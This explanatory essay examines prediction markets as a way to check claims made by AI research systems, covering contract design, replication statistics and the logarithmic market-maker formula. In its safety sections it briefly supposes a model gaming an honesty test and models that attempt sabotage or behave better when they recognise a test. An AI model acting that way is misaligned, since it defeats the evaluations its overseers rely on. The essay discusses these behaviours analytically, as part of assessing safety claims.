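# Betting markets as a check on claims made by AI research systems

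## What a betting market would add to the checking of AI research

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on the answer to a stated question, so anyone can read a contract's price as a probability. A recent proposal would run such markets on the output of AI research systems. People, AI systems or both would bet on which claims will hold up, and everyone else would use the prices to decide how much to trust each claim and which to test first.

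An AI research system is a program, usually several language models working together, that carries out research with little human help. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes an early one, The AI Scientist, which works in machine learning. It proposes ideas, drops those too close to the existing literature, writes and runs the code for an experiment, keeps notes on the results, fills in a conference-paper template section by section and reviews its own paper. The team sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference, where the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which. One scored above the average acceptance threshold for the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions.

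Readers can easily miss the faults that Yamada and colleagues list: code that does not implement the stated idea, mistakes in running the experiment, and inaccurate citations. Finding them requires opening the code and looking up the references. The team did some of this work by hand before submitting anything, and chose the three papers partly by whether the code implemented the idea and ran without errors.

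### Cheap claims and expensive checks

Here, a check means a direct test of a claim, such as a rerun of the code, an evaluation by an outside group, or a replication, which tests the same question again on new data. Checks take time and money, but producing claims now takes little of either. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat this as the central problem of automated science in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They argue that as the cost of producing one more hypothesis approaches zero, the cost of testing it in the physical world stays roughly the same, so generating ideas faster only moves the delay to the laboratory.

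Their examples show how hard it is to make testing faster or cheaper. Programs can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but someone still has to synthesise a material to check the prediction. Bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion by the estimate they cite, and the inflation-adjusted cost has roughly doubled every nine years. A trial needs volunteers, and a treatment for a chronic disease needs years of follow-up, however quickly a model generated it. A crop bred for drought has to grow through one or more seasons. Old data and simulations can screen out some bad ideas sooner, but old data mostly show correlations, and a simulation can be wrong in the respect that matters.

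Mathematics is the main exception, because a computer can check results written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding ten new results at roughly $2,000 in total, and each came with a Lean certificate. Two months later the company released results on 372 open problems in one day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that each took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. Only 42% of these results came with a complete certificate, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Even when a proof is certified, a person must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, so results in mathematics also queue for human checking, though the queue is shorter.

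The strain already shows at arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before journals review them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and that the latter produced almost 9,000 support tickets. As a stopgap, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month from 1 October 2026. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who complains that a small share of authors use up the volunteer moderators' time with low-quality papers and so delay good ones by days or weeks. These moderators only decide whether a paper meets a basic scholarly standard and do not rerun any of the work. The cap applies equally to careful and careless authors, probably because arXiv cannot quickly tell them apart.

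Yamada and colleagues built an AI reviewer and tested it on conference papers from after its model's training data ended. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. More important here, the test measured how well the program predicted a committee's decisions. A committee can accept a paper that is wrong, and neither the program nor the committee is penalized when that happens.

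### A bet on a replication

Suppose an AI system reports that a training method makes language models more honest. A sponsor opens a market in a contract that pays $1 if an independent team replicates the result by a set date, and nothing if the team tries and fails. The contract trades at $0.30. A researcher who has worked with the method thinks the chance of replication is 60%, so she buys. She will gain $0.70 per contract if the result replicates and lose $0.30 if it does not. If her estimate is right, her expected gain is $0.30 per contract.

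A trader who thinks a result is more likely to replicate than the price implies buys, which pushes the price up. Another trader, who has read the code and found a mistake in it, thinks the chance of replication is 0.10 and sells, which pushes the price down. Neither has to publish anything or persuade an editor. When the replication is done, the sponsor settles the market by deciding how the question turned out and paying the traders.

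*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports on markets in which people and trading programs bet together on "will replicate" contracts. It lists two marketing studies whose contracts both ended at $0.35, although only one of the studies replicated.

Two outcomes are too few to show whether $0.35 was a good price, so forecasters are scored over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The study that replicated adds (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225 and the one that failed adds (0.35 − 0)² = 0.1225, for a mean of 0.2725. A forecaster who says 0.50 every time scores 0.25, which the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that works on research reliability, uses as the baseline for someone with no information.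 If a market priced many claims at 0.35 and exactly 35% of them replicated, its prices would be perfectly calibrated, but its average score would be 0.2275, only a little better than the baseline. A middling score can therefore come from claims that are hard to predict as well as from bad forecasts.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) points out that a price sums up what traders believe but leaves their reasons private. Someone who sees the honesty result trading at $0.10 learns that something is probably wrong with it, but not that the code contains a mistake.

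### Idea futures

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the best-known version of this scheme well before there were AI systems to apply it to. In *Idea Futures* (Hanson, 1996), he dates his idea to the autumn of 1988 and notes that others turned out to have published similar ones earlier. The fullest early statement, *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990), begins with the complaint that peer review in universities is "just another popularity contest", and that academics earn publications, grants and tenure by telling a good story to the insiders of the day, whether or not their results later prove correct. Unlike investors who endorse a bad product, reviewers who endorse a bad paper take no personal risk.

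Hanson's remedy was to let researchers bet money on disputed questions, in markets named "idea futures" after the futures markets in corn. One illustration is Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists took the theory seriously. With a market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds that implied a 20% chance of vindication. His opponents would then have had to bet against him or let that figure stand, rather than just ignore or ridicule him.

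A second story concerns how such a market could pay for research. A foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle, and instead of choosing a team to fund it spends millions subsidising a market on the answer. Traders put the chance of a mass above a certain value at about 5%. A laboratory spends $300,000 on a three-year measurement, keeps the result secret, and finds that the chance is at most 0.1%. By then the market stands at 4%. The laboratory bets against a high mass until the price reaches 2.5%, publishes, waits while other physicists come round and the price falls to 0.7%, and sells its bets for a gain of $400,000. (Not everyone found the flow of money easy to follow. Hanson (1995), in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?*, goes over it again for a critic, Arthur Diamond, who thought it unclear how a donor would distribute funds this way.)

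The neutrino example shows the limits of using bets to pay for checks on AI claims. When the price moves from 4% to 0.7%, a bet on the low-mass side gains at most 3.3 cents per dollar contract. Gaining $400,000 therefore takes at least twelve million contracts, which cost more than $11 million. A rich foundation might support a market of that size on a question in fundamental physics, but nobody will do so for one of the hundreds of papers an AI system produces each week. On ordinary claims, the winnings will cover a cheap check, such as rerunning the code, when the price is far from the truth, and someone else will have to pay for the rest.

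The supply of bettors has changed since 1990. Tomašev and colleagues build on Hanson's idea by proposing that AI systems do the trading, as one stage in a longer market pipeline for machine-generated hypotheses. They note that human markets suffer from bias, friction and too few participants. AI traders could in principle price claims as fast as other AI systems produce them.

### Three uses for a price

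People who oversee AI research might use a betting market's prices to decide which claims to check first, to estimate how likely a claim is to be true before someone acts on it, and to penalise laboratories or AI systems that overclaim. A market good enough for the first purpose can be useless or harmful for the other two.

Ranking asks least. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 promising leads, of which 100 are sound, and a laboratory can test 50. Drawn by lot, the 50 would include about five sound ones. If instead the laboratory takes the 50 with the highest prices, and 30% of those are sound, it finds 15. It would still find 15 if every one of them had traded at $0.60, twice what it was worth, since only the order of the prices matters. The natural measure here is the AUC, the chance that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen claim that held up above one that did not; 0.5 is guessing. (The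 highest price is not always the best guide to what to test. For a safety claim that many people rely on, a price near $0.50 is a better reason to run a check than one near $0.98.)

Acting on a claim is different because the price itself has to be right. Prices must be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of all claims priced at 0.20 hold up, and likewise at every other price. A company might be deciding whether to rely on a monitoring program that, according to an AI system's report, catches sabotage by other AI systems. If it relies on the program, it gains 1 unit if the report is true and loses 9 if the report is false, so it should do so only when the chance that the report is true exceeds 0.90. A market price of 0.95 implies an average gain of 0.5 units. But if only 80% of the claims priced at 0.95 hold up, the company loses 1 unit on average each time it follows that price.

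An error of 0.15 in the market's high prices would barely affect its record. It would add 0.0225 (the square of 0.15) to the Brier score on those claims and less to the overall score, and it would not change the ranking. Anyone who wants to act on high prices needs to know how often claims with high prices fail, which takes many checks of claims that everyone already believes.

Penalties ask the most, since the cost of an error lands on a particular laboratory. One failed claim proves little. A laboratory that honestly puts its confidence at 0.90 will be wrong one time in ten, and a fine for each failure would teach it to publish only safe results. A run of failures is another matter. If outsiders check 20 such claims and only 12 hold up, bad luck is a poor excuse: with a true rate of 90%, a result that bad or worse would occur about once in 2,400 times, provided that the claims fail independently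 of one another. (Claims that all rest on one faulty dataset would not.)

But this evidence comes from the checks, and it would be just as good without a market. The price adds the power to penalise a laboratory before anyone has checked its claims, or for claims that no one will ever check, but such a penalty rests only on the traders' opinion. A market like this would have penalised Wegener for decades, because most geologists rejected continental drift long before it was confirmed. A laboratory that stands to lose money when its price falls also has a reason to buy its own contracts. It seems sensible to use prices to choose which of a laboratory's claims to check, and to base any penalty on the results of the checks.

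### What the scheme needs

All of these uses depend on two conditions. The first is that someone must eventually learn whether enough of the claims are true. Hanson expected most traders to sell long before a question was formally judged, as opinion converged, with few if any needing to wait for the verdict. That can work as long as a verdict remains possible, because a trader who buys a sound claim at a low price can expect the evidence to persuade others. Without any prospect of a check, traders would profit by predicting what other traders will think. The second condition, which Hanson also set, is that the question must be one on which, with enough study, one answer eventually stands out to nearly everyone who looks carefully. A claim such as "this model is safe" does not qualify until somebody specifies what would make it false.

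The other condition is that traders must know different things. In Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, Richard Borghesi, a finance researcher at the University of South Florida, warns that markets are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, traders on the betting platform Polymarket put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. The figure fell to 5% after the initial shock passed, while an infectious-disease researcher described the risk of a global outbreak as "very, very low". Most of the traders had presumably read the same headlines, even though they had traded about $14 million by the start of June.

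This problem could be worse with AI traders. Tomašev and colleagues worry about a "cognitive monoculture", in which AI systems built on similar models pursue the same ideas and run into the same dead ends. A trader who has rerun the code or knows of an unpublished attempt that failed adds information that the price did not yet reflect. But a thousand copies of one language model reading the same paper add about as much information as a single copy would. If that model also wrote the paper, the copies may well miss the same mistake it did.

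## Turning a research claim into something that can be bet on

Traders cannot bet on a claim until somebody writes down what would make it win. Take again the claim that a training method makes language models more honest. People could argue about that for years. A sponsor who wants a market on it has to put something narrower in its place, for example:

> This contract pays $1 if, by 30 June 2027, an outside team trains the same open model with the published method, tests it on at least 1,000 new questions from the named honesty test, and finds a higher score than the original model's, with p below 0.05. It pays $0 if the team completes the test and finds anything else. If no team reports by that date, the sponsor cancels all trades and returns the money.

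Almost every clause involves a choice, and most of the choices affect the price.

A bet on a paper has to specify which claim it covers, because one paper can report many results. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report the replications run by SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. They found 3,066 statistical results in a sample of 200 papers, about 15 per paper. A bet on a replication rate also has to specify whether it counts claims or papers. Of the 274 claims they tested, 55% replicated, but the figure was 49% when each of the 164 papers counted once.

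The contract also has to say what counts as the same test, though no wording does this completely. Tyner and colleagues imagine a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its example. Whether a replication today should use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim. For the honesty method, the equivalent question is whether the team may use a newer model. SCORE had reviewers assess each design before the work began, and a contract can require the same, so that people argue about the design before anyone knows the result. The contract should also name who reports the result and bar them from trading.

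Some claims may never be tested. SCORE had 1,500 papers eligible for replication; teams started on 198 and finished 164. A market on all 1,500 would have had to cancel about 89% of its contracts. If traders get a refund when a claim goes untested, the price estimates the chance that the claim passes if someone tests it. If untested claims paid $0 instead, a $1 contract on a claim with an 80% chance of passing if tested and a 10% chance of being tested would be worth only $0.08. Readers could mistake that price for doubt about the claim, when it mostly reflects the shortage of testers.

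### What the usual criterion leaves out

Most replication projects count a replication as successful if its result points in the same direction as the original and has a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. The projects also state the replication's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect as large as the original study reported. In SCORE the median power was 99.6%, so if the original effects were as large as reported, small samples would explain few of the failures.

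Most of the effects were probably smaller than the original papers reported. Measured as correlations, the median effect was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. A study with 285 participants has a 99% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but only about a 39% chance of detecting one of 0.10. If the true correlation were 0.10, a contract on that study would probably pay $0 even though the effect was real.

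Large samples create the opposite problem. With 10,000 participants, a correlation of 0.02 passes, although it explains only 0.04% of the variation. The honesty contract above has this flaw, since with enough questions it would pay $1 for an improvement too small for any user to notice. The sponsor could require a gain of at least five percentage points, but that would change both the bet and its price.

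Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success to the same project and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Under the strictest, a replication succeeded if the original estimate fell inside its confidence interval, the range of values that the new data support. The most lenient pooled the old data with the new, so the original result counted as evidence for itself. Not every definition suited every paper, so the samples differ slightly. Still, a trader who knew nothing about a paper except these averages would price a contract on its replication near $0.29 under the strictest definition and $0.75 under the most lenient.

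### The gap between the claim and the test

Replication is also only one of several tests that a contract could name. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE's results for three:

- Reproducibility means running the same analysis on the same data. Of 143 papers, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately.
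- Robustness means trying other reasonable analyses of the same data. Across 100 papers, 34% of reanalyses gave nearly the same number as the original, and 74% reached the same conclusion.
- Replicability, the test on new data, is where the 49% comes from.

Abatayo and 85 co-authors found in *Assessments of credibility in the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) that the measures are only weakly related to one another, according to the Center for Open Science's summary. A market on whether a paper will pass the cheapest test therefore probably can't replace markets on the other tests.

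When two outcomes are only weakly related, a market on one provides little information about the other. Suppose that 74% of papers reproduce, 49% replicate, and the correlation between the two outcomes is 0.2 (assumed for illustration). Then even a perfect market, which established for certain that a paper reproduces, would raise its estimated chance of replicating only from 49% to 55%.

Sponsors of markets on AI research will still be tempted to base contracts on reproduction, because rerunning code is the cheapest check. In the honesty example, the code might rerun perfectly and the result might replicate on new questions, even if the model had only learned to add "I'm not sure" to its answers because the test rewards it. Detecting this would require a contract on a different test of honesty. A sponsor can open several contracts on one claim, but the same traders would then be spread across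 more contracts.

### Which claims suit a market

Proofs that a computer can check do not need one. Running the checker costs less than running a market and gives a better answer.

Likewise, nobody should spend $200 subsidising a market to predict the result of a code or benchmark test that can be rerun for $20. A market may be worthwhile when the rerun requires training a large model, or when thousands of results are waiting for the same computers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing ideas in stages, first by computation, then in a small study and only later at full scale. A market can run between two stages to estimate the chance that an idea will pass the next, more expensive one.

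Markets could help most with laboratory findings, because checking them is slow and expensive, but bets on these findings are hard to settle. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, an experiment can fail because of trace impurities, contamination or drifting equipment. Suppose a correct finding fails to replicate in any one laboratory 20% of the time. A contract that pays $1 if a single attempt succeeds is then worth $0.80, even if everyone is sure the finding is right. Allowing two independent attempts and requiring one success raises that to $0.96. It also roughly doubles the chance that a false finding passes by luck, from 2.5% to 5% under the usual criterion.

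Broad theories have no decisive test, which the philosopher Michael Thicke raised as one of the objections to science markets in *Prediction Markets for Science* (2017). A market needs a question whose answer can be determined, preferably soon, and many important scientific questions meet neither condition. The designer therefore substitutes a question that does, and its price can mislead people about the theory they care about. For example, a market on whether language models understand what they read would in practice be a market on next year's score on some reading test.

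A defender of markets can answer that scientists make the same substitution whenever they test a theory by experiment, and that a contract at least puts it in writing, where people can object to it. That seems a good answer to the worry about misleading prices. It is a weaker answer to the worry that markets will draw attention towards questions with clear-cut answers, because if funding follows prices, researchers have a reason to work on whatever can be settled soon.

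Tomašev and colleagues, who favour markets, concede that forecasting markets are poorly suited to exploratory work that may take decades to produce results. They would reward such work afterwards, by selling investors shares in whatever prize an idea eventually earns. But they also admit that nobody has an objective way to measure an idea's impact, so their proposal only postpones the problem of defining success.

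### Why safety claims are harder

Safety claims tend to be worded in ways that make it hard to write a contract on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger of misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) through numbered claims, one of which is "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". This claim is itself a probability, and it concerns a fault that by definition nobody has found, so a sponsor would have to bet on something else, such as whether outside testers find a specified kind of sabotage within six months.

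Even a well-specified test is weak when the event is rare. Suppose a developer claims that its model attempts sabotage in at most one task in a million, and testers run 10,000 tasks. They have a 99% chance of seeing no sabotage if the true rate is exactly one in a million, and a 90% chance if it is ten times higher. A contract that pays $1 if there is "no sabotage in 10,000 tasks" would therefore be worth $0.99 in the first case and $0.90 in the second, and would usually settle the same way in both. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tasks without sabotage. Even those would prove little if the model behaved better when it recognised a test, and Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

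Long horizons distort the price as well. At 5% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth $0.61 today, so the price doesn't equal the probability unless the sponsor pays interest on the traders' money. The model will also probably have been replaced long before the bet pays out.

A contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction will trade near zero whatever traders believe. Even someone who puts the chance at 10% should pay nothing for it, because nobody will be left to collect. One workaround is for a sceptic to give the worried person $100 now, to be repaid with a larger sum in ten years if the world is still there. At 5% interest, an ordinary loan would require a repayment of $163, and a borrower who sees a 10% chance of extinction should be willing to promise up to $181. But a sceptic who sees a 10% chance of an ordinary default needs $181 just to break even, so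 no repayment would leave both better off. Markets about catastrophe therefore have to cover something earlier and survivable, such as an incident of a given size or a model crossing a danger threshold.

The developer also holds most of the evidence. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use, and had not noticed it earlier. If a contract on whether those safeguards were working had been settled from the company's statements during those months, it could easily have paid the wrong side.

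Outside evaluators can reduce this problem, depending on their access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers' organisation, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had much more access in a second project on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes eleven weeks of work, with about 15 staff interviews and internal data on unreleased models, computing and staffing. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

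Redaction is less of a problem for settling a contract than for pricing it. Settlement requires only the verdict, and METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but traders have to price the contract without the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models, which only employees knew about, raised one estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress from about 1.7 times its earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

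### Three contracts on one safety claim

Take the claim "this model does not meaningfully speed up AI research", made about a model that a company such as Anthropic uses internally. Reading "meaningfully" as "by a factor of two or more", a sponsor could write any of these:

1. The report contract pays $1 if the company's next public risk report says that AI makes its research less than twice as fast.
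2. The progress contract pays $1 if METR, given internal data, estimates that the company's models improved less than twice as fast over the past year as in an earlier period.
3. The time-horizon contract pays $1 if METR finds that the model's time horizon is under 40 hours. (The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes about half the time.)

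A contract that pays on what a company reports is the easiest to settle, but the company controls the outcome. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The contract would have paid $1 based on a public sentence that omitted most of this uncertainty. Forecasters already work on such questions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the chance that Google DeepMind reports crossing one of its AI-research thresholds by the end of 2027 at roughly 31%. That is a forecast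 of what DeepMind will report, which may differ from what its models can do.

The progress contract replaces the company's own claim with an outside measurement. METR's headline finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The contract would therefore have paid $1 for "less than twice", although most readers took the finding to mean "twice". Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The contract would have to specify the analysis before trading opened, or pay in proportion to the estimate so that the difference between 1.9 and 2.0 would change the payout only slightly.

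More computing or more staff could also speed up progress, so measuring progress doesn't isolate the effect of AI on research. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the explanation and guessed, with wide uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The measurement also covers a whole company over a year in which it used several models, while the original claim was about one model.

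The time-horizon contract does concern a single model, but it measures what the model can do alone and doesn't directly measure how much faster a research team works with it. The measurement is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 20 hours could then be anything from 9 to 46 hours, a range that includes the 40-hour threshold. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so a bet on that rate would be safer than one on the horizon itself.

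In a direct test, the company would randomly assign research teams to work with or without the model for several months. No developer racing its competitors will readily agree to that, because the teams without the model would lose whatever speed it provides.

Even a thorough outside check may not give a yes-or-no answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That finding is useful to a regulator, but no contract can pay out on it. The sponsor would have to require the evaluator to agree in advance to give a number or to say whether the claim is "more likely than not", and traders would then be betting partly on the evaluator's judgement.

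### A pipeline from idea to payout

All the contracts so far need a person to word them, which is slow if AI systems produce hundreds of claims a week. Tomašev and colleagues make the fullest recent proposal for automating the process. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. Register. The AI system records a digital fingerprint of its prompt, the material it was working from and its experimental plan on a ledger that nobody can alter, which proves who had the idea and when.
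2. Forecast. Independent AI critics stake computing credits on whether the idea is theoretically sound and physically workable.
3. License. The idea becomes a tradeable asset, and laboratories that can run the experiment buy a share of the rights.
4. Pay on validation. When the experiment succeeds, a program automatically sends royalties to the system that had the idea.

For findings already announced, they add a replication escrow. The market holds back part of the discoverer's income, offers an independent laboratory a bounty to replicate the finding, and releases the held money to the discoverer only if the replication succeeds. This settles who pays for the check, at least for findings that earn money. A safety claim such as "our monitor catches sabotage" may earn no royalties, so somebody else would have to fund its bounty.

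Someone still has to define success for the pipeline, and it needs proof that the experiment took place, because laboratories could fake it. Its forecasting stage also differs from the markets described so far, because Tomašev and colleagues want the price to reflect an idea's value adjusted for risk. An idea worth $10 million with a 2% chance of working and one worth $250,000 with an 80% chance would both be priced at $200,000. An investor may not mind, but someone deciding whether to believe the idea learns almost nothing from that figure. A contract that pays $1 or $0 depending on the result of a stated test keeps the probability separate, and the investor can multiply it by the idea's value afterwards.

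A further difficulty is that critics bet before laboratories decide which ideas to license. Laboratories will mostly license the ideas that critics have priced highly, since those look like the best investments. Ideas with low prices will go unlicensed and untested, so the critics who bet against them will have no result that settles their bets, and nobody will learn which of those critics were wrong.

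## How trades are turned into a probability

A contract has no price until somebody trades it. On a stock exchange, traders post offers in an order book, a list of the prices at which they will buy or sell, and a trade takes place when two offers match. Order books work badly for obscure questions because too few people trade on each one. Suppose a sponsor opens order books on 10,000 claims made by AI systems and attracts 200 traders, each of whom follows 50 claims. The average claim has one trader. If she finds a mistake in the code behind the claim, she may want to sell the contract at $0.50, but there is nobody to buy it.

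Posting an offer and waiting is unattractive too. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, points out that news can make the price of a long-standing offer wrong, and a faster trader can then accept it. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, add that an offer in a thinly traded market reveals information with little chance of a reward. In an ordinary betting market, one person's gain is another's loss, so anyone offered a bet on an obscure claim should wonder what the other side knows, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody bets. Real markets survive partly because people bet for fun or overrate their own judgement, but that probably won't sustain a market on one of thousands of claims about training methods.

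The usual solution is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price for buying or selling and adjusts it after every trade. One informed trader is then enough to produce a useful price. The sponsor funds the program and expects to lose some money on it, so informed traders can expect a profit without finding another trader who will lose to them. The standard formula is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which was developed from an older method for paying a single forecaster.

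### Paying for an honest forecast

Suppose the sponsor asks one reviewer how likely a claim is to pass its check, and pays her once the result is known. A scoring rule is the formula that sets her pay from her forecast and the outcome. One obvious rule rewards exaggeration. It pays her *r* dollars if the claim passes and 1 − *r* if it fails, where *r* is her forecast. If she believes the chance is 0.80, reporting 0.80 earns her $0.68 on average, while reporting 1 earns her $0.80.

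A scoring rule is proper if the honest forecast earns the most on average. The logarithmic rule, which dates from 1952, pays *a* + *b* ln *r* if the claim passes and *a* + *b* ln(1 − *r*) if it fails. Here *a* is a fixed fee and *b* sets the size of the stakes. If the reviewer believes the chance is *p*, her expected pay is

*a* + *b* [*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)].

If a trader believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, raising *r* slightly changes her expected payoff at a rate of *b* [*p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)]. This rate is positive when *r* is below *p*, zero when they are equal and negative when *r* is above *p*, so her expected payoff is highest when she reports exactly what she believes.

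With ten reviewers, though, the sponsor gets ten different numbers and ten bills. Hanson's solution was to keep one current forecast that anyone may replace. Whoever replaces it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. She can't change the old forecast, so on any single trade honesty still pays best. (A trader who expects to trade again can sometimes gain by misleading the others first.)

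*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts. Suppose *b* is 100, one trader moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.80, and another moves it back to 0.60. If the claim passes, the first trader gains $47.0 and the second loses $28.8. The sponsor pays the difference, $18.2, the same amount it would have paid for a single move from 0.50 to 0.60.

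### The market maker's formula

Traders can use the same rule by buying and selling contracts. Let *q*₁ be the number of "yes" contracts that the market maker has sold, each paying $1 if the claim passes, and *q*₂ the number of "no" contracts, each paying $1 if it fails. The market maker keeps track of a cost function,

*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes, here two. A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises *C*. The price of a "yes" contract is the rate at which *C* rises as traders buy more of them:

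*p*₁ = exp(*q*₁/*b*) / [exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*)].

The two prices always add up to 1. Take *b* = 100 and a trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80:

1. Before any trade, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are both zero, so *C* is 100 ln 2 = 69.3 and the price is 0.50.
2. At a price of 0.80, exp(*q*₁/100) must be four times exp(0), so she has to buy 100 ln 4 = 138.6 contracts.
3. *C* is now 100 ln(4 + 1) = 160.9. She pays the increase, $91.6, or about $0.66 per contract.
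4. If the claim passes she collects $138.6, for a gain of $47.0. If it fails she loses the $91.6.

The logarithmic scoring rule gives the same two figures, 100 ln(0.80/0.50) and 100 ln(0.20/0.50). If she believes the chance is 0.80, she expects to gain $19.3 on average by moving the price to 0.80. She would expect $16.7 if she stopped at 0.70 and $14.8 if she went on to 0.90.

The sponsor's loss is always less than *b* ln 2 dollars, which is $69.31 when *b* is 100. If the claim passes, the sponsor pays out *q*₁ dollars, having collected *C*(*q*) − *b* ln 2 from the traders. The loss stays below *b* ln 2 because *C*(*q*) is always larger than *q*₁. The same holds if the claim fails.

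This ceiling applies to an opening price of 0.50. A sponsor who knows that only a fifth of similar claims pass might open at 0.20 instead. Even if traders correctly predicted the result of every claim, the sponsor's average loss would be about $50, but a single claim that passed could cost up to $161.

### What 10,000 claims would cost

The value of *b* determines both how easily trades move the price and how much the sponsor can lose.

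| *b* | Price after a $10 purchase at 0.50 | Cost of moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80 | Sponsor's maximum loss per claim | Maximum loss on 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | $9.16 | $6.93 | $69,300 |
| 100 | 0.55 | $91.6 | $69.3 | $693,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.505 | $916 | $693 | $6.93 million |

A careless $10 bet makes a doubtful claim look solid when *b* is 10, but even a well-informed trader with $10 barely moves the probability when *b* is 1,000. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) notes that this dependence on *b* makes the LMSR hard to use across many different user-created markets, and markets on AI research claims are much like these.

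Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, worked out the trade-off for traders who dislike risk. When *b* is small, each trader moves the price most of the way to her own opinion, so the price keeps swinging and takes many trades to settle. When *b* is large, the price settles sooner, but traders stop buying before it reaches what they jointly believe. The resulting bias is roughly proportional to *b* when *b* is small. Adding traders reduces the error in their pooled opinion, but the choice of *b* still involves a trade-off between slow settling and bias.

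Organisers seem to choose *b* by copying a value that worked before. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a 2021 market on 41 experiments. The market used *b* = 100 because an earlier replication project had, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether another value would have changed the results. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) also used 100 for markets of AI traders.

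The sponsor usually loses much less than the maximum. If *b* is 100, half of the 10,000 prices end at 0.80 and half at 0.20, and these prices are well calibrated, the sponsor loses an average of $19.3 per claim, or $193,000 in all. This assumes that somebody eventually checks every claim. The sponsor loses nothing on prices that never leave 0.50, but those prices add no information about the claims.

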